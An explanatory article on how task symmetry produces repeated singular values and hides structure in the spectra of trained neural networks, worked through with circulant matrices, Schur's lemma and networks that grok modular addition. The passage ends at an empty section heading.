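# How symmetry produces repeated singular values and hides structure in trained neural networks

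## What researchers read from the spectrum of a trained network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through long chains of multiplication and addition, and it stores most of what it learns in training in tables of numbers called weight matrices. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from those numbers what procedure a network carries out. One standard method, from linear algebra, is to split a matrix into separate directions, rank them by strength, and study the strongest. The ranked list of strengths is the spectrum of the matrix.

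Singular value decomposition works well for separating the directions that matter in a network when their singular values differ. When several singular values are equal, it returns arbitrary mixtures of those directions, which can make an orderly algorithm look diffuse. Symmetry in a task or its data produces equal singular values, and some of the tasks that interpretability researchers have analyzed most completely are symmetric.

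### Singular values and principal components

A weight matrix turns one vector, or list of numbers, into another. Each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the entries of the input. A network's first matrix is its embedding. It has one row for each symbol the network can receive, and each row is the vector that represents its symbol. For example, a network that represents the numbers 0 to 112 with vectors of length 128 has an embedding with 113 rows and 128 columns. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them.

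The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0.$$

The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, ordered from the largest $\sigma_i$ to the smallest. The vectors $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. If the input is $v_i$, the output is $\sigma_i u_i$. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and the $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular vectors. Keeping only the first $k$ terms gives the closest approximation to $W$ that uses only $k$ directions.

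Principal component analysis (PCA) is the singular value decomposition of a table of data, with one row per data point, after subtracting each column's mean. The first component is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the earlier ones. The variance along a component is its squared singular value divided by the number of points.

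The points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have mean zero. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 16 along the rising diagonal and 4 along the falling diagonal, and the singular values are the square roots of these sums, 4 and 2. PCA returns the two diagonals, with 80 per cent of the variance on the rising one. If one cause had pushed points along the rising diagonal and another had pushed them along the falling one, PCA would have found both.

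### Few large values, or many similar ones

Researchers usually read a spectrum as that example suggests, taking each large singular value to represent one feature. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, applies this reading to attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the network design behind current language models) that move information between positions in the input. It treats the singular vectors of a head's matrix as the head's "most significant features" and the singular values as measures of how strongly the head transmits them. *Beyond Components* (2025) likewise reports "surprisingly clean and interpretable sub-computations" in single singular directions.

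In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when this reading is justified. They trained a toy attention head to respond only when one particular feature was present at one position and a second feature at another. The trained head had a single large singular value, and its singular vectors lined up with the two features. They proved that this must happen if the features spread evenly in all directions. The singular vectors still lined up with the features when the head had to detect twenty feature pairs, but the researchers had given each pair a different target strength, from 26, 25, 24 and so on down to 7. If the twenty strengths were equal and the features $x_i$, $y_i$ were perpendicular and of equal length, the ideal matrix would be a multiple of $\sum_i x_i y_i^\top$. Using the same rotation to mix the $x_i$ among themselves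 and the $y_i$ among themselves leaves that sum unchanged, so individual singular vectors would match individual features only by chance.

In real language models, the singular vectors often seem to be the right axes. For the heads that Franco and colleagues examined in Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for the attention on a given word. The effect vanished when they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the spectrum fixed.

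Researchers decide which singular values count as large by comparing them with those of a random matrix. A large matrix of independent random entries has a predictable spectrum, given by the Marchenko–Pastur law. For 128 rows and 512 columns whose entries have standard deviation $s$, nearly all singular values fall between 0.5 and 1.5 times $s\sqrt{512}$. Values outside this range, called outliers, may reflect learned structure. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that most singular values of trained networks match the random prediction and that only the singular vectors of the largest ones deviate from it. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports a case in which a classifier's weights have as many outliers as there are classes.

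The size of a singular value is only a rough guide to its importance. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found that the smallest singular values of some transformer matrices also carry information, and that removing them after fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) considerably harms the model's performance.

A flat spectrum, with many values of similar size and no outliers, can lead researchers to conclude either that the matrix is mostly noise or that the network uses a distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definition, in which each entity is represented by a pattern over many computing units and each unit helps represent many entities. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. A representation can be distributed in this sense without using many directions,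 because a pattern over a thousand neurons is still a single direction. Since a spectrum describes directions, calling a representation distributed because its spectrum is flat makes a stronger claim, that the information is spread over many directions and no small set of components carries an identifiable part of the computation.

Researchers often summarize the spectrum with one number, an effective rank, which has several definitions. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) uses the stable rank and an entropy-based measure, and *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the participation ratio. The last two columns apply each formula to a pair of singular values.

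| Measure | Formula | Values 4 and 2 | Values 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$ | 1.25 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_i\sigma_i^2)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^4$ | 1.47 | 2 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$, with $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$ | 1.89 | 2 |

The measures give different scores when the nonzero singular values are unequal, but they all give $r$ when there are $r$ equal nonzero values. A score of 10 can therefore come from ten unrelated features, from noise, or from a few structures that each occupy several equally strong directions.

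### A network that adds on a clock

To find out which of these it is, researchers need a network whose algorithm they already know. The main test bed is addition modulo a prime $p$, where the network is given $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trains on some of the $p^2$ possible pairs and is then tested on the rest.

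*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses addition modulo $p=5$ to show that a network can fit its training examples perfectly whether or not it has found the rule. A network trained only on 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2 can store these three answers in a lookup table, but the table has no entry for 2+4. A network that has found the rule outputs the correct answer, 1.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers can switch from memorising answers to learning the rule very late in training. When trained on half the division table modulo 97, their network fitted the training examples in under a thousand steps but needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy on unseen ones. They named this delayed jump grokking. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it also occurs beyond algorithmic tasks.

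In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that such a network uses after the jump. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and vectors of length 128 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs for $p=113$.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ likewise, for a few frequencies $w=2\pi k/p$ with $k$ a whole number. Each input becomes an angle on a circle.
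2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, using the school identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. This adds the angles.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output matrices compute

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

and add up the results over the frequencies. The score peaks where $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

With $p=5$ and $k=1$, each step is 72 degrees. The sum 3+4 becomes 216+288=504 degrees, which is one full turn plus two steps (144 degrees). So $c=2$ scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81. For $p=113$, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones, because some wrong answer always scores $\cos(2\pi/113)\approx 0.998$. But different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, and only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

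Nanda and colleagues found strong evidence that the network computes with waves at five key frequencies, $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine and a sine at each frequency give ten directions, which reproduce the matrix from neurons to output scores with an error under 0.55 per cent of its size. When they discarded everything in the neurons' activity outside these directions, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by half. When they discarded only the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that equal odds on all 113 answers would give.

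Their account also explains the long delay. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The wave-based circuit then grew until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. They could detect this growth because deleting the key frequencies from the output increasingly hurt performance on the training examples. The sudden jump in accuracy on unseen pairs came only afterwards, while weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, was removing the memorised answers.

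### Groups

Addition modulo $p$ is an example of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation has an operation in the set that undoes it. On a clock with $n$ hours, the operations "move forward by $k$ hours" form the cyclic group, and they give the same result in any order.

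The rotations and reflections that map a regular polygon onto itself also form a group. A square has eight of them. The order in which they are applied matters, because a quarter turn followed by a flip gives a different result from the same flip followed by the quarter turn. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form the permutation group $S_5$, which Power and colleagues used as a training task alongside modular arithmetic.

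A symmetry of a task is an operation that leaves the task unchanged. For example, adding 1 to both $a$ and $c$ in every line of the addition table keeps every line true.

### What equal singular values leave open

If the two inner points of the earlier example move outwards, from (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), the four points form the corners of a square. Both singular values are then 4, and the variance is the same in every direction. The diagonals through the points still satisfy the definition of principal components, but so does any other perpendicular pair of axes, including the horizontal and vertical. *σ-PCA* (2023) calls this a "subspace rotational indeterminacy"; when the values are all distinct, only the signs of the vectors are free. Software still returns one pair of axes, but which pair depends on rounding errors or slight noise. The plane is well defined, but a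 researcher who inspects its axes one at a time may find that each mixes two separate causes.

In the network of Nanda and colleagues, two frequencies contribute to the output scores with nearly equal strength. The cosine and sine each have strength 44.1 at frequency 14, and they have strengths 44.8 and 44.5 at frequency 41. If the scores are arranged in a table with a row for each pair of inputs and a column for each answer, these strengths are, up to a common factor, four of the table's singular values. An SVD of the table could easily return four directions that each mix the two frequencies, although the network keeps them separate.

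Equal singular values are called degenerate, as are equal eigenvalues (the stretch factors of a square matrix along directions that it does not turn). The number of times a value occurs is its multiplicity. Interpretability researchers also use "degenerate" in an unrelated sense. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use it to mean that many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function or reach the same loss, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses it the same way. For instance, the matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ in an attention head affect the output only through their product, so doubling every entry of $W_O$ and halving every entry of $W_V$ leaves the output unchanged, even when all the singular values of both matrices are distinct. Degeneracy of the loss landscape is a relation between different settings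 of the weights, whereas a degenerate spectrum is a property of one matrix at one setting.

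## Why symmetry forces singular values to repeat

Suppose a network represents each hour of a five-hour clock by a vector, and a 5×5 matrix records how similar any two of the vectors are. If the similarity depends only on how far apart the hours are (1 for an hour and itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.1 for hours two steps apart), the matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.1&0.1&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.5&1&0.5&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.1&0.1&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

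Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. The eigenvalues of $C$ are 2.2, 1.147, 1.147, 0.253 and 0.253. These are also its singular values, because $C$ is symmetric and its eigenvalues are all positive. Replacing 0.5 and 0.1 with other numbers would change the eigenvalues, but four of them would still form two equal pairs.

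A line of algebra explains the pairs. Let $S$ be the matrix that moves every entry of a vector one hour forward. Since $C$ treats all hours alike, shifting a vector and then multiplying by $C$ gives the same result as doing the two in the other order, so $CS=SC$. Matrices with this property commute. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$C(Sv)=S(Cv)=\lambda\,(Sv),$$

and the shifted vector $Sv$ is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. For the constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) this gives nothing new, because shifting doesn't change it, and its eigenvalue 2.2 occurs once. Every other real eigenvector changes direction. If a shift merely multiplied it by a real number, five shifts would multiply it by that number's fifth power. Five shifts bring every vector back to where it started, so the number would have to be 1 and the vector constant. Each remaining eigenvalue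 therefore has at least two independent eigenvectors.

### Schur's lemma

Counting the repeats for other groups requires a few definitions. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each operation $g$, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For the clock, the matrices are the powers of $S$. All the representations here preserve lengths and angles, as rotations, reflections and permutations of coordinates do. A subspace is invariant if no operation moves a vector out of it. An irreducible representation, or irrep, has no invariant subspaces except the whole space and the zero vector.

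*Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) illustrates these ideas by swapping the two coordinates of a plane. The swap leaves (1, 1) unchanged and reverses (1, −1), so each of these directions spans an invariant line. The matrices that commute with the swap have the form $\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\b&a\end{pmatrix}$, with eigenvalue $a+b$ along the first line and $a-b$ along the second. These eigenvalues usually differ, so a symmetry doesn't have to produce repetition. It does so only if one of its irreps has at least two dimensions.

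Schur's lemma covers that case. Suppose a symmetric matrix $M$ commutes with every $\rho(g)$ of an irrep. $M$ has at least one real eigenvalue $\lambda$, and the vectors with $Mv=\lambda v$ form a subspace. As with the clock, $M\rho(g)v=\rho(g)Mv=\lambda\rho(g)v$, so the group never moves a vector out of this subspace. An irrep's only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space, and this one contains an eigenvector, so it must be the whole space. Therefore $M=\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the irrep has $d$ dimensions, $M$ has a single eigenvalue, repeated $d$ times.

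Most spaces contain several irreps. The other half of the lemma is that a matrix that commutes with the group can't map vectors from one irrep into a different one. The vectors in the first irrep that the matrix sends to zero form an invariant subspace, and so do the vectors it produces in the second. Since neither irrep has a smaller nonzero invariant subspace, the map between them is either zero or one-to-one and onto, and in the latter case the two irreps would be the same up to a change of coordinates. If a five-dimensional space splits into three different irreps of dimensions 1, 2 and 2, every symmetric matrix that commutes with the group has eigenvalues with multiplicities 1, 2 and 2, as $C$ does, and any further repetition is a coincidence.

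An irrep's isotypic subspace is the part of a space that belongs to that irrep. The plane of vectors that $C$ multiplies by 1.147 is an example. Symmetry determines this plane but not any axes inside it.

Weight matrices are rarely symmetric and often not even square. The corresponding condition for a weight matrix $W$ is equivariance, $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)=\rho_{\text{out}}(g)W$, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in step. Because $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)$ preserves lengths,

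$$\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^\top W^\top W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)=W^\top\rho_{\text{out}}(g)^\top\rho_{\text{out}}(g)W=W^\top W.$$

So the symmetric matrix $W^\top W$ commutes with the group, and Schur's lemma applies to it. Since its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of $W$, the singular values must repeat in the same way.

### Paired frequencies and arbitrary axes

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. On a clock with $n$ hours, the wave of frequency $k$ has the entry $e^{2\pi ikj/n}=\cos(2\pi kj/n)+i\sin(2\pi kj/n)$ at hour $j$. A shift by one hour multiplies the wave by a single complex number. Each wave therefore spans an irrep with one complex dimension, and Schur's lemma alone allows $n$ different eigenvalues.

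The pairs arise because the matrix contains only real numbers. Reversing the sign of $i$ throughout the equation $Cz=\lambda z$ gives $C\bar z=\bar\lambda\bar z$. The wave of frequency $k$ turns into the same wave running backwards, which is the wave of frequency $n-k$, so the eigenvalues at $k$ and $n-k$ are complex conjugates. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues, so these two are equal. If the first row is $c_0,c_1,\dots,c_{n-1}$, the eigenvalue is

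$$\lambda_k=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}c_j\cos(2\pi kj/n),$$

which for the five-hour matrix is $1+\cos(72^\circ k)+0.2\cos(144^\circ k)$.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Real eigenvectors (entry at hour $j$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | constant |
| 1 and 4 | 1.147 | $\cos(72^\circ j)$, $\sin(72^\circ j)$ |
| 2 and 3 | 0.253 | $\cos(144^\circ j)$, $\sin(144^\circ j)$ |

A real circulant matrix that isn't symmetric still has paired singular values. *On the spectra of g-circulant matrices and applications* (2019) notes that its eigenvalues at $k$ and $n-k$ remain complex conjugates, so they have the same absolute value. The singular values of a circulant matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so they come in equal pairs too. For example, the circulant matrix with first row 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 has singular values 1.5, 1.249 (twice) and 0.664 (twice).

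Frequency 0 has no partner, and neither does frequency $n/2$ when $n$ is even. For example, *Linear Semi-discrete Polyharmonic Flows of Closed Polygons* (2025), a study of how polygons change shape, uses a circulant matrix with eigenvalues $-4\sin^2(\pi k/n)$. For a polygon with twelve corners, the eigenvalues form five equal pairs, plus 0 and −4, which each appear once.

The choice of axes within a pair is arbitrary. One eigenvector of $C$ for the eigenvalue 1.147 is the cosine wave (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). Rotating it by an angle $\varphi$ towards the sine wave gives $\cos(72^\circ j-\varphi)$, the same wave with a different starting point. With $\varphi=36^\circ$ it becomes (0.809, 0.809, −0.309, −1, −0.309). Multiplying either vector by $C$ multiplies every entry by 1.147, so singular value decomposition software could return either vector or any other rotation.

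Mixing within one frequency does little harm, since every axis of the plane is still a wave of frequency 1. It does much more harm when different frequencies have the same eigenvalue. Replacing both 0.5 and 0.1 with 0.3 gives the eigenvalues 2.2 once and 0.7 four times. Now (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) is as valid an eigenvector as any wave. It contains both frequencies, but a researcher looking at it would have no reason to think of waves.

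### Irreps that occur more than once

If an irrep occurs several times in a space, a commuting matrix can mix the copies, but it has to mix them the same way along every dimension of the irrep. *PolarAdamW* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a network that processes points in three-dimensional space. Some of its channels carry a 3D vector for each point, and the network has to behave the same way however the scene is rotated. A layer may add half of one channel to another, but it can't treat the $x$ coordinate differently from $y$ or $z$. If $B$ is the matrix that mixes the channels, the full matrix is $B\otimes I_3$, which applies $B$ separately to each of the three coordinates.

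Each singular value of $B$ then occurs three times. With 64 vector channels, one of the sizes that Zhang tested, the full matrix has 192 rows and columns but at most 64 distinct singular values. Symmetry also cuts the number of free weights from 36,864 to 4,096. In general, if an irrep has $d$ dimensions and occurs $m$ times, and the only matrices that commute with it are multiples of the identity, it contributes $m$ singular values, each repeated $d$ times. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same block form for symmetries of training data.

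Networks that learn a group's multiplication table involve the regular representation, in which the group acts on a space with one coordinate for each group element. Over the complex numbers, every irrep of dimension $d$ occurs $d$ times in this space, so its copies together form a block of $d^2$ dimensions. The block sizes add up to the number of group elements. For example, the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle has two irreps of dimension 1 and one of dimension 2, so the block sizes are 1, 1 and 4, and $1+1+4=6$.

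In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) worked out the spectrum of symmetric matrices on this space, as part of a theory of word statistics. Invariance means that the entry in row $g$ and column $h$ depends only on the operation that leads from $g$ to $h$, so it equals $f(g^{-1}h)$ for some function $f$ on the group. For each irrep $\rho$ they form the small matrix

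$$\hat f(\rho)=\sum_g f(g)\,\rho(g),$$

which has $d$ rows and columns. Its $d$ eigenvalues are also eigenvalues of the large matrix, each repeated at least $d$ times. Symmetry alone therefore allows a block to have up to $d$ distinct values.

For the triangle, let $f$ be 1 for the operation that changes nothing, 0.2 for each of the two rotations, 0.6 for one reflection and 0.3 for each of the other two. In the two-dimensional irrep, the matrices of the two rotations add up to $-I$, and those of the three reflections add up to zero, so $\hat f=0.8I+0.3F$, where $F$ is the matrix of the reflection with value 0.6. Since $F$ has eigenvalues 1 and −1, $\hat f$ has eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.5. The full 6×6 matrix has the spectrum 2.6, 1.1, 1.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2.

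If instead all three reflections have the value 0.4, the spectrum is 2.6, then 0.8 four times, then 0.2. The reflections are conjugate, which means that turning the triangle converts one into another. Storan and colleagues show that whenever $f$ has the same value on all conjugate operations, $\hat f(\rho)$ commutes with the irrep. By Schur's lemma, it is then a multiple of the identity, so its $d^2$-dimensional block has only one eigenvalue. For example, the permutation group $S_5$ has an irrep of dimension 6, so for such an $f$ one eigenvalue repeats at least 36 times.

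### Nearly equal values

In trained networks, noise and incomplete training make exact equality unlikely, but singular vectors become unreliable well before their values are equal. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+\delta&\varepsilon\\\varepsilon&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the coupling $\varepsilon$, the eigenvectors are the horizontal and vertical axes, and their eigenvalues differ by the gap $\delta$. The coupling rotates both eigenvectors by the angle $\tfrac12\arctan(2\varepsilon/\delta)$, since this is the rotation that brings the off-diagonal entries to zero. What matters is the size of the coupling relative to the gap. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the rotation is:

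| Gap $\delta$ | Rotation of the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 0.01 | 31.7° |
| 0.001 | 43.6° |

At 45 degrees, each eigenvector is an equal mixture of the two original directions. The eigenvalues hardly change in any of these cases, because a disturbance of size 0.01 can't change an eigenvalue by more than 0.01. A researcher could therefore measure the spectrum accurately and still get nearly meaningless axes.

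The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, bounds the movement of a whole group of eigenvectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a form that needs only the gaps of the undisturbed matrix. Let the disturbance $E$ have size $\|E\|$, the most by which it can stretch a vector of length 1. For a group of $d$ neighbouring eigenvalues,

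$$\|\sin\Theta\|_F\le\frac{2\sqrt d\,\|E\|}{\text{gap}},$$

where the gap is the distance from the group to the nearest eigenvalue outside it. The left side combines the sines of the angles between the old and new subspaces, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

The gaps inside the group don't appear in the bound. Suppose noise of size 0.02 disturbs the five-hour matrix. The nearest eigenvalue to the pair at 1.147 is 0.253, so the gap is 0.894 and the bound is 0.063, which means the plane of frequency 1 tilts by less than four degrees. For a single eigenvector from the pair, the gap is the distance to the other eigenvalue in the pair, which is zero, so the theorem gives no bound. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) notes that the original theorem is about subspaces because repeated eigenvalues cause this problem. Individual eigenvectors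 can be compared only after rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible.

Yu and colleagues also give a version for the singular vectors of any matrix, following a 1972 theorem by Wedin. For a group of $d$ neighbouring singular values in a matrix whose largest singular value is $\sigma_1$,

$$\|\sin\Theta\|_F\le\frac{2\,(2\sigma_1+\|E\|)\sqrt d\,\|E\|}{G},$$

where $G$ is the smallest difference between the square of a singular value in the group and the square of one outside it. Again the gaps inside the group don't matter.

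Sampling can also turn exactly equal values into nearly equal ones. The rotations of an ordinary sphere have irreps of dimension 1, 3, 5 and so on, but a finite set of points on the sphere doesn't have the full symmetry. *Condition Numbers and Eigenvalue Spectra of Shallow Networks on Spheres* (2025) analyses networks with one hidden layer whose neurons point in finitely many directions. It proves that, after the neurons are weighted to allow for uneven spacing, the eigenvalues fall into blocks, and the spread within a block shrinks as a power of the spacing between directions. The blocks then appear in the spectrum as clusters separated by gaps larger than the spread within each.

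### Effective rank counts every repeat

Repetition raises the effective rank by a definite factor. Take distinct singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ and repeat each of them $d$ times. The participation ratio becomes

$$\frac{(d\sum_i\sigma_i^2)^2}{d\sum_i\sigma_i^4}=d\,\frac{(\sum_i\sigma_i^2)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}.$$

For the entropy-based measure, let $p_i$ be the share of $\sigma_i$ in the sum of the distinct values. After the repetition, $d$ values have the share $p_i/d$ each, and

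$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i d\cdot\frac{p_i}{d}\ln\frac{p_i}{d}\Bigr)=d\,\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Both scores grow by a factor of exactly $d$. In the network for 3D scenes, a channel mixer $B$ with an effective rank of 4 gives a full matrix with an effective rank of 12, although the layer has only learned how to combine channels.

The scores rise further when singular values are also equal across irreps. Subtracting column means, as PCA does, removes the constant direction from the clock matrix and leaves singular values of 1.147, 1.147, 0.253 and 0.253. The version with 0.3 everywhere off the diagonal leaves four singular values of 0.7. Both sets add up to 2.8, but from the first set to the second, the participation ratio rises from 2.19 to 4 and the entropy-based measure from 3.21 to 4. The second matrix scores higher even though it is simpler to describe, with one off-diagonal number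 instead of two.

### A symmetric task can have asymmetric solutions

Repetition is forced only if the matrix itself commutes with the group, and a symmetric task doesn't guarantee that a trained network's matrices do. For example, replacing $x$ with $-x$ leaves the equation $x^2=4$ unchanged but turns the solution 2 into the other solution, −2. Similarly, relabelling the inputs and outputs of a network by a symmetry of its task gives a network that performs equally well but may have different weights.

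Addition modulo a prime $p$ has other symmetries besides the shifts. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero $k$ also preserves the addition table, because $ka+kb=k(a+b)$. Replacing $x$ by $kx$ turns a wave of frequency $f$ into one of frequency $kf$, and because $p$ is prime, a suitable $k$ turns any nonzero frequency into any other. If a network's matrices respected these multiplications as well as the shifts, all 56 frequencies for $p=113$ would be equally strong.

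The network of Nanda and colleagues relies on only five frequencies. Doubling every number would give an equally good network with the frequencies 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9 in place of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 (a frequency above 56 is equivalent to 113 minus itself). Each training run selects one such set, so the maps $x\to kx$ make frequencies equal only on average over many runs. Within one network, the shifts explain why the cosine and sine of a frequency would be equally strong, but not why frequency 14 would be about as strong as frequency 41.

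He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, showed how this selection can happen. Their network has one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs, and it trains on the complete table of a group. Each neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every irrep. Using an approximation of the loss that holds while the output scores are small, they proved that each neuron almost surely ends up with one irrep and its complex conjugate. For commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the constant one, they also showed that if the phases of the input and output weights already match, the irrep with the largest initial amplitude survives, and its lead over the others grows exponentially.

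Each neuron settles on one irrep, which breaks the symmetry, but a wide network can restore it. He and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, the neurons spread evenly over all the nontrivial irreps. In their experiment with 1,024 neurons on a group equivalent to addition modulo 15, the seven pairs of frequencies had nearly equal shares of the neurons. Neurons in this regime train almost independently, so one frequency is unlikely to crowd out another across the network. Ordinary training can end quite differently, as it did with the five frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues.

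The shares are even because the random initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and early training affects every frequency of a commutative group alike. The multiplications can't explain the even shares, because 15 isn't prime, so no allowed multiplication turns frequency 1, which takes 15 steps to repeat, into frequency 3, which takes five. For groups with irreps of different sizes, He and colleagues found that more neurons settle on the larger ones, because a random start gives an irrep with more dimensions more initial weight. An irrep's share therefore depends partly on how training begins.

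Even within one frequency, equal singular values require many neurons. A neuron with a single wave $\cos(wx+\theta)$, where $w$ is $2\pi/p$ times the frequency, occupies only one direction in the plane of that frequency. With $N$ such neurons of equal amplitude and phases $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, the overlap of any two weight vectors is proportional to $\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$. The physics paper *Birth and long-time stabilization of out-of-equilibrium coherent structures* analyses the matrix with entries $\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)/N$. Its only two nonzero eigenvalues are $(1+m)/2$ and $(1-m)/2$, where $m$ is the length of the average of the unit vectors at angles $2\theta_i$.

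A single neuron has $m=1$ and only one nonzero eigenvalue. Three or more evenly spaced phases give $m=0$ and two equal eigenvalues. If 1,024 neurons are shared among seven frequency pairs, each frequency gets about 146. Random phases then give an $m$ of around 0.07, so the two singular values of a frequency would typically differ by about 7 per cent.

### Interchangeable tokens at the start

A network for modular addition receives each of the $p$ numbers, or tokens, as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, every relabelling of the tokens is equally likely. The symmetry at the start therefore includes all $p!$ permutations of the tokens, far more than the $p$ shifts of the clock.

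A matrix that commutes with all permutations has one number along the diagonal and one everywhere else. An example is the version of the clock matrix with 0.3 in every off-diagonal place, whose eigenvalue 0.7 is repeated four times. For $p$ tokens, the repeated value appears $p-1$ times. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) proves a related result for a larger group. If a matrix commutes with every rotation and reflection that leaves a vector $v$ in place, it multiplies $v$ by one number and everything perpendicular to $v$ by another. The Fourier waves are not special at this stage, because any set of perpendicular axes would describe the tokens equally well.

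The distribution of starting weights has this symmetry, but a single draw can be far from symmetric. For a random embedding $W$ with mean zero, the average of $WW^\top$ over many draws is a multiple of the identity. But for a single draw with 113 rows and 128 columns, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the largest singular value is about thirty times the smallest.

Training then introduces the structure of addition. The complete addition table is symmetric under shifts and multiplications, but not under most other permutations. A random 30 per cent of the table, like the sample Nanda and colleagues used, is generally only approximately symmetric even under shifts. The training method also affects which symmetries remain. Zhang proves that AdamW, a common method that scales the step for each weight separately, gives different updates when the axes rotate. Exchanging two tokens only exchanges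 their weights, so AdamW still treats all tokens alike, but it doesn't treat a wave over many tokens the same way as a single token.

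## Addition modulo a prime: circles that PCA does not show

A grokked network for modular addition places the numbers on circles, one for each frequency it uses. Each circle lies in a plane, so a plot of the embedding's first two principal components ought to show one. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) made such a plot for a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, with a vector of length 256 for each number. The plot showed no structure while the network had only memorised its examples, but by the time the network answered unseen pairs perfectly, the 53 points had formed a circle.

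Liu and colleagues also measured the effective dimension of the embedding, which is the exponential of the entropy of the principal components' shares of the variance. Across 100 runs, it rose until the network generalised and then fell sharply. They took this fall as a sign that the network had found a low-dimensional structure. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) reports the same order in transformers trained modulo 97, where the entropy-based effective rank of the matrix feeding the neurons fell fastest about 900 steps after accuracy on unseen pairs had reached 95 per cent.

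A clear circle in the top plane means that one frequency is strong enough for PCA to separate it from the others. The network may still use more than one. Liu and colleagues warned that no dimensionality reduction method is guaranteed to find structure. One of them, Kitouni, later wrote in *Some thoughts on Grokking* that the circle can be "spread out" over many components at different frequencies.

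### Four circles in eight directions

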